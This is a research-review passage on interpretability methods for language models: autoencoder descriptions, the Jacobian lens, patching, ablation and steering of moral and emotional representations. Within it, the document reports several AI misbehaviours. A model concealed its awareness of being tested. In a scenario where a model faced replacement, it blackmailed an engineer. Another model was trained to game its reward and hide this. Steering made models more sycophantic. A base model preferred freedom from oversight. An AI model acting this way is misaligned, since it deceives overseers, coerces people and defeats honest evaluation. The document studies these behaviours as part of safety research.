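They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Long before the reply began, the descriptions referred to the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples with the prompt translated into English but the response left in its original language. These examples are independent evidence for the descriptions. In another case, the model reported the correct answer to a sum,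 491, after a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph, which traces how features influence an output, supported this.

The audit also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, the model declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

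To measure this more systematically, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of them referred to an evaluation. Two transcripts from real coding sessions (4%) met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. The researchers also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. This lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

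These results are good evidence that something in the activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that an internal state that tracked artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would have produced the same pattern. The rates also don't measure degrees of belief, because they depend on how many points the researchers sample. In the blackmail scenario, the measure showed less awareness than the model expressed openly.

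### Whether a good reconstruction makes a description true

Šekrst and Geld object more generally that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. In their example, a description lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry", and then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the list alone. If so, deleting the rest of the description, or replacing it with a false account of what the state does, would hardly change the score.

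Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested something close to this by removing individual claims from descriptions. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but removing a false claim related to the text harmed it more than removing an unrelated false one. If a passage about Korean royal records leads the verbalizer to name a chronicle the passage never mentions, the name still helps the reconstructor because it points to the right region of activation space. The experiment covered only claims about the input text, which anyone can check, and not claims about the model's internal reasoning.

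Other work supports the objection. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports cases in which reconstruction depends on wording that makes a false claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased with the standard method, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting what the model would do. Chen's alternative, which trains the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single best guess, limited this increase in three model families. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that performance on all their tests improved at first, but that long training could reduce it on some of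 the auditing tests.

One of the method's successes gives a further reason for caution. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could find the cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not help. But the autoencoder's verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained knowledge of those flaws. Its descriptions could therefore have included information from its weights that was not in the activation.

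A description can therefore be false even when the reconstruction is good. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for recurring themes and checking them by other means. For the pharmacy story, a description might read "theft of medicine; excuses the father because his daughter is ill". A researcher can easily compare the first half with the prompt, but the second half is a claim about why the model reached its verdict. To check that claim, the researcher would have to change what the model represents about the illness and see whether the verdict changed.

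### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a simpler way to get words from an activation, without training a second model to write them. It starts from the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in a final-layer activation would change if we slightly changed each number in an earlier one. The Jacobian lens averages these tables over many token positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix, $J_\ell$, for each layer $\ell$. It then treats the result like a final activation:

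$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the usual rescaling. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

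The basic lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) traced some of the noise to token positions that distort the average. They grouped similar activations, fitted a separate matrix to each group and gave little weight to the groups that produced poor lists. The improved lens revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

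Unlike a probe, the lens is built from effects on the model's output, averaged over a thousand other prompts. If "justified" appeared near the top of the list while the model processed the pharmacy story, that would mean such an activation generally makes the word more likely. But we would still have to change the activation in that story to find out whether it affected the verdict.

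## Testing whether the model uses the information

Researchers test whether a model uses the information in an activation by changing the activation while the model runs and observing the effect on the answer. Activation patching replaces the activation with one from another run, while ablation removes a component's contribution.

### Activation patching

Suppose a sympathetic telling of the pharmacy story gives a logit gap of +2 and a condemning telling gives −10. To patch layer 20, a researcher would

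1. run the model on the sympathetic story (the "clean" run), and save the activation at the final token after layer 20
2. run the model on the condemning story (the "corrupt" run), and record the gap
3. run the condemning story again, but overwrite the activation at the same layer and position with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from there
4. record the new gap.

The names "clean" and "corrupt" are only conventions, and the researcher can also patch in the opposite direction. The recovery score measures how far the patch moved the gap:

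$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupt}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupt}}$$

If the patched gap is +0.6, then R = (0.6 + 10)/(2 + 10) = 10.6/12, or about 0.88. The patch moved the verdict 88% of the way from the condemning run to the sympathetic one. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing. The score falls below 0 if the patch pushes the verdict the wrong way, and rises above 1 if it overshoots. The score is unreliable when the two runs have similar gaps. If the gaps differ by only 0.2, a stray change of 0.1 in the patched gap shifts the score by 0.5.

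The score also depends on where the researcher patches. At the final position after the last layer, it is always 1, because the model computes its output from that activation alone. At the same position in the earliest layers, it is near 0, because both prompts end with the same question and little of the story has reached that position. The useful finding is the layer where the score rises. Even there, patching a whole activation copies everything that differs between the runs at that point, including tone, facts and any verdict the model has already computed.

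### Ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, the average output over many prompts, or the output from a randomly chosen prompt. Suppose a head adds 4 to the gap for sympathetic stories and 2 for condemning ones. Setting its output to zero lowers both gaps, and later layers may behave abnormally without a contribution that is always there. Replacing its output with the average adds 3 in both cases, which removes the head's contribution to the difference between the framings but keeps its average contribution to the gap.

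### Restoring and removing

Restoring an activation tests whether it is enough to change the answer, given everything else in the run, while removing one tests whether the model needs it. The tests can give different results when several components carry the same information. If either of two heads can produce a Yes alone, restoring one produces a Yes, but removing one changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, restoring one doesn't change the answer, but removing either does. A null result from one test is therefore weak evidence that a head doesn't matter.

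Patching also misses whatever the two prompts have in common. A head that detects a request for a verdict would behave the same way in both runs, so patching it would have no effect, even if the model could not answer without it.

### Moral framing before and after instruction tuning

Konrad and colleagues used both methods to study sympathetic framing. They took 50 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and 50 from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of each. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. For each dilemma, they subtracted the Yes/No gap for the condemning version from the gap for the sympathetic one.

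| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift in the logit gap | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95% interval | −0.09 to +0.16 | +9.48 to +14.82 |
| Dilemmas with a positive shift | 51% | 83% |
| Best probe accuracy | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Cosine of framing and judgement directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

Probes decoded the framing from both models with at least 0.85 accuracy at every layer, but only the tuned model's verdict changed. Word cues could explain some of the probes' accuracy.

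In the tuned model, the cosine between the framing and judgement directions stayed below 0.05 up to layer 22 and peaked at 0.31 in layer 25. In the base model it never exceeded about 0.05. Konrad and colleagues emphasise that the tuned model's cosine at layer 25 is 8.4 times the base model's, but this ratio means little because the base model's cosine is close to what two random directions would give.

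The two tellings often differ in content as well as tone. In one dilemma, a servant dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic version praises his loyalty, while the condemning version describes how the family he served used him when he could not understand what they were asking. The model's answer about whether the actions were justified may therefore be about the servant in one version and the family in the other.

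### Patching and ablating the tuned model

Konrad and colleagues patched the residual stream at the final token in layer 20, using the 83 dilemmas whose two gaps differed by at least 2. Copying the condemning state into the sympathetic run gave a recovery score of 0.885, but the reverse gave only 0.521. For the 65 dilemmas whose gaps differed by at least 4, the scores fell to 0.787 and 0.234.

They attribute this asymmetry to the model's default. Its average gap was about −12 for condemning versions, −8 for abstract ones and 0 for sympathetic ones, so a patch towards No has less to overcome. Another possible reason is that the patch changes only the final position, so heads in later layers can still attend to the rest of the story in its original framing. Condemning passages may influence those heads more than sympathetic ones do.

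A second experiment removed the framing information more selectively. The researchers found the four directions that best captured the differences between sympathetic and condemning activations, then removed any part of them along the judgement direction. Deleting the resulting directions from the stream at layer 20 shrank the framing shift by 82%. Deleting the judgement direction alone shrank it by 20%, and deleting four random directions shrank it by at most 23% across 20 attempts. So at layer 20 the tuned model uses framing information that has not yet become a lean towards Yes or No. A cosine near zero is therefore poor evidence that information goes unused, since later layers can convert it.

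To find where this conversion happens, Konrad and colleagues measured how much each head's output differed between the framings along the judgement direction. The strongest heads were in layers 23 and 24. Replacing the outputs of the top ten with their averages cut the shift by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads with the same distribution across layers. Over ten draws, this raised the shift by 0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.95.

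The control is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose the ten heads for differences in their outputs along the judgement direction, and averaging the outputs removes those differences. The experiment does show that later layers don't make up for most of the loss. The researchers also chose and tested the heads on the same 100 dilemmas, which tends to exaggerate effects, as Liga and colleagues point out.

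Another ten heads opposed the shift, and ablating them raised it to 14.65. Ablating all twenty left a shift of 7.51, which equals the original shift plus the two separate effects (−7.14 and +2.47). Neither group seems to adjust when the other is ablated.

Pleasant language alone does not produce the alignment at layer 25. For 30 pairs of positive and negative descriptions of things like food and weather, the cosine at that layer was only 0.02, and it stayed near zero when the moral question followed the descriptions. The evidence is weaker that the pathway leads to a judgement about justification in particular, because the framing direction's peak cosine was 0.31 for "Yes" and "No" but only 0.07 for "justified" and "unjustified", barely above the 0.05 for "north" and "south".

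All ten tuned models in the study changed their verdicts with the framing, by 3.6 logits (Llama 3.1 8B) to 17.8 logits (Qwen 2.5 32B). However, the contrast with a base model comes from a single pair.

### Whether the base model was giving a verdict

Konrad and colleagues conclude that framing has no causal effect on the base model's judgement. They report patching and ablation only for the tuned model, so this conclusion depends on the absence of a shift and the flat cosine similarity.

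The lack of a shift in the Yes/No gap is good evidence that the model doesn't use the story's framing to set the gap. Rewriting the story changes everything the model could encode about its framing, so if the model used any of it, the gap should change unless opposing effects cancel out. The flat cosine adds little, because in the last layer it nearly repeats the first result, and in earlier layers it doesn't measure whether the model uses the framing.

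But the base model's gap may not reflect a judgement. The confidence intervals imply that the shift had a standard deviation across dilemmas of about 14 logits in the tuned model and only about 0.6 in the base model. Switching between two long passages with different narrators, facts and tone usually changed the base model's gap by less than one logit. The gap between Yes and No therefore seems to have hardly depended on the story, as we would expect if the base model wasn't treating either word as an answer.

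A positive control, such as a story followed by a factual question with an obvious answer, would help and would also rule out a technical fault. Konrad and colleagues warn that loading Gemma 3 with standard tools can silently replace its unembedding matrix with random numbers, which makes the cosines look like noise at every layer. They used their own loader to avoid this, but their base-model result looks much like this symptom.

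Other base models do make moral judgements when the prompt has a suitable format. Liga and colleagues found this by giving seven base models and their tuned versions sentences that break off after "is morally". For prompts without the word "morally", they first added two examples, "A sunny day at the beach is good" and "A flat tire on the highway is bad". In Llama 3.2 1B, these examples raised the probability of an evaluative next word from 2–16% to 31–63%. A base model may therefore need suitable wording or examples in the prompt before its next word can be read as a judgement.

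Patching individual heads changed the moral answer in all of these models, base and tuned. The effect was also distributed similarly across the heads before and after tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. In the four smallest pairs, the effects were larger in the base version. Liga and colleagues also ablated each model's ten most important heads on 400 scenarios that they had not used to choose those heads. This removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, while ablating ten random heads removed 1 to 3%.

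Those prompts change the act itself, from comforting a child to mocking one, so they don't show that base models use framing. Reblitz-Richardson found some related evidence in the base version of OLMo-2 7B. Deleting the direction for one moral foundation worsened the model's continuations about that foundation more than its continuations about others. But the experiment had no control with random directions, so the result is only suggestive. Yu and colleagues compared seven matched pairs of models and found that the base versions already had moral structure, which further training rearranged.

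There is good evidence that instruction tuning doesn't create these representations. The evidence on whether the base model uses framing is narrower. It suggests only that Gemma 3 4B doesn't use framing to choose between Yes and No. A better test would add "What he did was morally" after the same stories and patch the base model there.

### Fictional stories and the final token

Fans have argued about the events in both series for years, so the models may have learned verdicts on them from their training data. Since both tellings describe the same event, a memorised verdict should partly cancel out, though one telling might trigger it more strongly. When Konrad and colleagues replaced names with labels such as "Servant H" in 40 of the dilemmas, the tuned model's shift fell from 8.96 to 6.19. The plots were still recognisable, so replacing the names doesn't fully remove the problem. Many of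 the events are also extreme, including the killing of about 80% of the world's population, and the results may not carry over to smaller dilemmas, such as the theft of a bottle of medicine.

"Sympathetic framing" also covers several kinds of account. In 17 dilemmas the tuned model judged the sympathetic version more harshly, and in 15 of those the wrongdoer was telling the story. Leaving out those 15 dilemmas raises the mean shift to 15.22. A first-person excuse apparently has the opposite effect from a sympathetic description by someone else.

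The probes, the patches and the logit gap all concern the last token of the prompt. A chat model that explains its answer could use the framing in later sentences, or correct for it. The base model almost certainly uses tone for something, because tone helps predict how a passage continues. A test of one token pair at one position would miss these effects.

### Compensation after ablation

When researchers remove a component, others sometimes make up for part of the loss. In the best-known case, GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", which a few attention heads copy to the end of the sentence. If researchers ablate these heads, backup heads do some of the copying instead, so the original heads seem to matter less than they do.

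Testing one head at a time also misses backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 heads in GPT-2 Small by the effect of removing each one. This ranking was poor at picking out eight known backup heads, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also ranked the heads by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed, and this ranking scored 0.94. Researchers can therefore find many backup heads by removing heads together.

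Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this apparent repair is already present in the intact model. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the gap and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds, so together they contribute 3. Removing the first neuron lowers the gap by 3 instead of 5, because the later neuron also stops subtracting 2. This looks like repair, although nothing has switched on to compensate.

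Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four tuned models that judged factual statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the correct answer. They varied the signal in these neurons from its normal strength through zero to its reverse. Of 81 later units, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. If a backup switched on only after a serious loss, its contribution would instead stay flat and then rise. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well.

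The experiment covers one task and units whose output weights favour or suppress words like "true" and "false", so it may not explain every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia 410M one by one. Heads that had been suppressing the output nearly stopped doing so, as this account predicts, and the net contribution of backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct connection to the backup heads did not reproduce their response, so the loss must affect them indirectly.

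Ahmad and colleagues also show that the usual replacement values remove different amounts of signal from different prompts. Even the average value, which removes about the right amount overall, can remove far too much or too little from a single prompt. This makes the sizes of two ablation effects hard to compare. A large effect is still evidence that the model uses the information, and compensation mainly makes conclusions drawn from small effects less reliable. For example, the 41% of the framing shift that remained in Gemma might not come from heads that contribute that much in the intact model.

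### States the model never normally enters

An intervention can create an activation that no prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the normal activations for one kind of story fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre.

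Grant and colleagues found such departures with several common methods, including sparse autoencoder reconstructions. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it may trigger a computation that never happens on ordinary prompts. The model could then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Adding a penalty when training the directions to patch reduced the departures without losing accuracy, but they describe this as only a first step.

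Normally nobody knows which patches work for the wrong reason, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and Liu and Chen switched them off to find out which interventions had relied on them. The distance between a patched activation and normal ones was a poor sign that a patch had used a hidden pathway. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", successful patches that used one tended to be closer to normal activations than successful patches that did not.

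Liu and Chen used a better test, which measured downstream effects. They forced later neurons to stay within their normal ranges and checked how much of the decision remained. The test detected most of the planted pathways, but it often failed when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended strongly on out-of-range activity, and no successful patch of a whole activation did. This result is reassuring for the layer-20 patches in Gemma, which also copied whole activations from real runs. However, the same check detected at most 2.6% of the cases with unusual combinations. The tasks also involved grammar and names, not moral verdicts.

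### Patching along a single direction

Replacing a whole activation copies too much for a precise claim about framing, so researchers often patch only the part along one direction. If $h$ is the current activation, $h'$ is the saved one and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the result is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big((h' - h)\cdot v\big)\, v$$

Some methods train $v$ to produce the desired answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this training can find a direction the model doesn't normally use. Their example is a tiny network that turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which always equals $x$. The first number is disconnected because it isn't used to compute the output, and the second is dormant because it is always zero.

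Suppose the input is 1, so the activation is (1, 0, 1), and we patch from an input of 5, where it is (5, 0, 5). Patching the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. But patching along the direction halfway between the first two numbers gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again. The disconnected number differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant number, which affects the output through a pathway the network never uses without the intervention.

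Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. They trained directions to carry the order of the two names, then patched between sentences with opposite orders to make the model output the wrong name. In the table, a reduction above 100% means the patched model scored the wrong name higher than the right one on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in the correct name's lead | Answers flipped |
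|---|---|---|
| Direction in a feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part the copying heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The effect of patching the direction in the feed-forward block depended largely on the direction's disconnected part, and patching the entire block didn't help at all. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues think patches there are safer because everything earlier layers computed at that position must pass through the stream, whereas information can bypass a feed-forward block.

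They also show that editing a fact in a model's weights can work through a dormant pathway, even in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This weakens Budding's argument from the edit that relocated the Eiffel Tower, because an edit can succeed without changing the mechanism that normally supplies the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the tiny network, even the direction for the third number has a disconnected part, because raising the third number by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. They calculate that without that part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5.

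This calculation leaves the trimmed direction shorter than length 1. If we restore its length, the patch gives 5 again, but so does the trimmed version of the misleading direction. If we don't, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine one. Either way, the test can't identify the misleading direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the three numbers would swap the roles of the two directions. Their argument depends on real models, where the parts belong to separate components.

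Wu and colleagues reply that flipping only 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, given that the model gets over 90% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift of almost half the lead matters, because several such components together could flip the answer. The whole-block result seems more informative, because replacing the block's entire activation should have moved the answer towards the wrong name if the block normally carried the order of the names. Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Many directions could fit one pair without generalising to any other.

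The results from planted pathways partly support both sides. When Liu and Chen trained directions for the "he" or "she" task in models with easily visible hidden pathways, 81 to 100% of the successful patches relied mainly on those pathways, so the search does exploit them when they are available. The figure was at most 7% for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal was stronger.

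They then searched unmodified models for directions outside the main ones. In Pythia 6.9B, none of 2,232 successful patches depended strongly on out-of-range activity, which suggests that the genuine signal was spread over more directions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, about 30% of the successful patches on subject–verb agreement depended strongly on such activity. These may be natural examples of the problem, but confirming this would require knowing the true mechanism.

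The framing experiment in Gemma is less likely to have this problem, because Konrad and colleagues computed their four directions from differences between real activations in the residual stream and did not train them to change the verdict. They left a comparison with trained directions for later work.

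## Changing moral judgements and preferences by steering

Patching can only give an activation a value that some other prompt produced. In steering, a researcher chooses a direction, adds a multiple of it to the activation while the model runs, and observes how the output changes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $\alpha$ sets how far to move the activation along $v$. A negative $\alpha$ moves it the opposite way. Researchers usually get $v$ from a difference of means, but they can also build it by adding the directions of several features from a sparse autoencoder.

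In the earlier example with a two-entry residual stream, the framing direction was (3, 4), so $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), and the judgement direction was (2, 0). Adding 2.5$v$ to the average condemning activation, (1, 1), gives (2.5, 3) and raises the logit gap from 2 to 5. Subtracting 2.5$v$ lowers the gap to −1. The gap changes this regularly only when we steer at the final layer. If we steer at an earlier layer, later layers process the altered activation, and the effect may level off or reverse.

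An $\alpha$ of 10 is a large push if activations typically have a length of 20, but a tiny one if they typically have a length of 1,000. Researchers therefore often give the strength as a fraction of the average activation length at that layer, so a strength of 0.1 moves the activation by a tenth of that average.

### Controls for a steering experiment

Any large enough steering vector will disturb a model's output, so a changed answer doesn't show that the vector represents the concept in its label. The basic control is to steer with random vectors of the same length, but this control is easy to pass. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with whatever direction the later layers respond to. Any vector with a cosine of 0.16 would look ten times as effective, even if it represented an unrelated concept such as formal language. A harder test is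 to steer with vectors for other concepts, built from the same kind of text.

A good study also varies the steering strength and plots a dose-response curve. If $v$ stands for care, adding more of it should make the answers steadily more caring, and subtracting it should make them less so. If adding and subtracting $v$ have the same effect, steering is probably disrupting the model. To check for such disruption, researchers also test whether the steered model can still do unrelated tasks.

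The behaviour they measure should also differ from the text used to derive $v$. If the vector came from sentences about cruelty and the test asks how much cruelty matters, steering could succeed just because the sentences and the test share vocabulary.

### Emotion vectors and Claude's preferences

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, without using the word or its direct synonyms. To get a vector for "desperate", they averaged the model's activations over the stories about desperate characters and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed from the vector the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral dialogues.

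The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user reports taking Tylenol and feeling great, raising only the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams makes the later layers' activations align more with the "terrified" vector.

To measure the model's preferences, the researchers wrote 64 activities, asked the model to choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and converted the choices into Elo scores. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The researchers then measured how strongly each activity's description activated each emotion vector. The Elo scores had a correlation of 0.71 with activation of the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with activation of the "hostile" vector.

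Part of this comes from the contrast between harmful activities and all the others. Without the 16 activities that the researchers classed as unsafe or misaligned, the correlations in their published scores are only about 0.49 and −0.51. Some activities also don't fit the pattern. For example, "Work on something you find genuinely boring" has one of the highest "blissful" activations and the second-lowest "hostile" activation, but an Elo score of only 1159.

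The steering experiment added an emotion vector to the descriptions of half of the activities, at a strength of 0.5 in the middle layers, and left the other half unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, which would increase a 50% chance of being chosen to 77%. The "hostile" vector lowered them by 303 points, which would reduce a 50% chance to 15%.

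They repeated this with 35 vectors. The better an emotion's activation had predicted preference, the more steering with it changed preference in the same direction (r = 0.85). This is more convincing than a comparison with random directions, because all the vectors were applied at the same strength and general disruption would not put their effects in the predicted order. But the 35 tests are not independent. A language model's ratings of each emotion's pleasantness had a correlation of 0.76 with how well the emotion predicted preference, so much of the result could come from a single scale running from unpleasant to pleasant.

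The base model gave almost the same result (r = 0.87), even though the vectors came from the tuned model. Its preferences differed from the tuned model's mainly on harmful activities. For example, "be free from human oversight and monitoring" scored 1619 in the base model and 620 in the tuned one. It seems that the link between emotion vectors and choices existed before the later training, and that this training changed how the model ranks such activities.

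Information about preferences is also present in layers where changing it has little effect. The correlations of the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors with preferences stayed about the same across all layers, but steering with them strongly affected preferences only in the middle layers.

### Steering beyond the normal range

A strength of 0.5 is high. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered with "blissful" at 0.3 and asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it described making someone's day brighter and didn't mention fraud. They acknowledge that strong steering may degrade the model's perception of the activity. Some of the 212 points could therefore come from the model choosing an activity it no longer recognises.

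The steering is also much larger than the differences in activation between activities. The published activations appear to be cosines with the emotion vector. For "blissful" they run from −0.019 to 0.038, a range of about 0.06, while steering added 0.5 on the same scale. If the effect were proportional to the strength, moving across this whole range would change an activity's score by only about 24 points, while the actual scores span 2,364. This estimate is rough, because the effect may level off well before 0.5 and other emotions could contribute. But it shows how steering along a direction can have a large effect even if that direction explains little of the model's ordinary behaviour.

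To find out whether the model normally relies on a direction, researchers have to remove the natural variation along it, as Konrad and colleagues did with the framing directions in Gemma. Steering with a negative $\alpha$ isn't equivalent, because it can push the activation far past zero. For example, when Sofroniew and colleagues steered against "calm", the model wrote in a panic.

### Blackmail and impossible tests

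Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model in situations very unlike the stories. In one, the model manages a company's email and learns that an executive who is about to wipe the model is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. They used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. In another, the model has to write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It can pass the tests by exploiting a pattern in the test lists, which is a form of reward hacking (satisfying the measure of success while defeating its purpose).

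| Steering, at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70% as the steering strength for "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1. The same increase for "calm" reduced it from about 65% to about 10%. The steering strength was a tenth of that used in the preference experiment.

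These results are hard to attribute to shared vocabulary. The stories were about things like lost jobs and family secrets, not code, and the model's writing shows no emotion in the reward-hacking transcript that the researchers present for "desperate". A pleasant–unpleasant scale doesn't explain the blackmail results either, because steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common.

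Some effects do not grow steadily with steering strength. Blackmail peaked when the researchers steered towards "angry" at 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, the model exposed the affair to the entire company and so gave up its leverage. This would look like an improvement if only blackmail were counted. As a side effect, steering towards "calm" made the model more likely to flatter users or go along with their mistaken beliefs.

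There is some evidence that the "desperate" vector affects blackmail even without steering. Among six versions of the blackmail prompt, those that produced more blackmail also activated the vector more strongly before the model began its reply. With only six prompts, this is suggestive at best.

The model need not feel desperate for steering to have these effects. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, and that they track the emotion relevant to the next words rather than a lasting mood. Steering may therefore work by making the model write the assistant's part as it would write a desperate character.

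### Moral foundations in fourteen models

Yu and colleagues directly steered moral concepts in the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They used a language model to expand a standard set of one-sentence scenarios to about 200 for each of the five moral foundations. To make the steering vectors, they subtracted the average activation for sentences about breaking a social convention, which have the same format but aren't about morality.

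To check that these vectors capture more than the style of the scenarios, they measured the models' activations on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, posts about each foundation lay further along that foundation's vector than posts about social norms. The separation was modest. In the base model where it was strongest, a foundation post ranked above a social-norm post about 66% of the time on average (chance is 50%), using the best layer for each foundation.

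They then steered each model while it rated the items of a moral foundations questionnaire from 1 to 5. The score for an item is the average of the five ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives 3 a probability of 10%, 4 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 30%, the score is 4.2. This score detects small shifts that would not change the model's top choice.

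For each of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, Yu and colleagues tried seven steering strengths from −0.20 to +0.20 at every layer. In 68 of them, the score rose nearly linearly with strength in at least one layer, with strength accounting for at least 90% of the variation in the score. But the effects were often small. Based on the slopes they report, the strongest steering raised the score by about 0.28 points in the tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 0.08 in its base version, and by about 0.52 points in the tuned Mistral 7B and 0.03 in its base version.

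Steering within this range of strengths mostly preserved the models' general ability. None of the 11 models checked lost more than 2.25 percentage points on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The test is uninformative for the tuned Qwen3 model, which scored 26% without steering, because guessing would give 25%.

Yu and colleagues also steered with sparse autoencoder features in four models. For each foundation, they took the ten features whose directions were closest to its vector and added them together. The combined features had a larger effect than the original vector in 17 of 20 cases. This suggests that a few features are enough to change the answers. However, the features are not independent evidence, because the researchers chose them for their similarity to a vector they were already testing. In the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the combined features also lowered the score on the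 knowledge test by about 3.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the original vector.

### Choosing the best layer after the fact

The figure of 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it sounds. For each combination, Yu and colleagues kept the layers with a positive slope and a nearly straight line, then reported the one with the steepest slope. The models have dozens of layers, so even an irrelevant direction would have many chances to meet these criteria.

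Suppose that a model's layers give only five independent chances, because neighbouring layers behave alike, and that an irrelevant direction is equally likely to raise or lower the score at each. It would raise the score at one or more layers 31 times out of 32, or about 68 times out of 70. The lines would also have to be nearly straight, but this isn't hard to achieve with small pushes, because most smooth responses look straight over a short enough range. The scores also contain no sampling noise, because they come directly from the model's probabilities.

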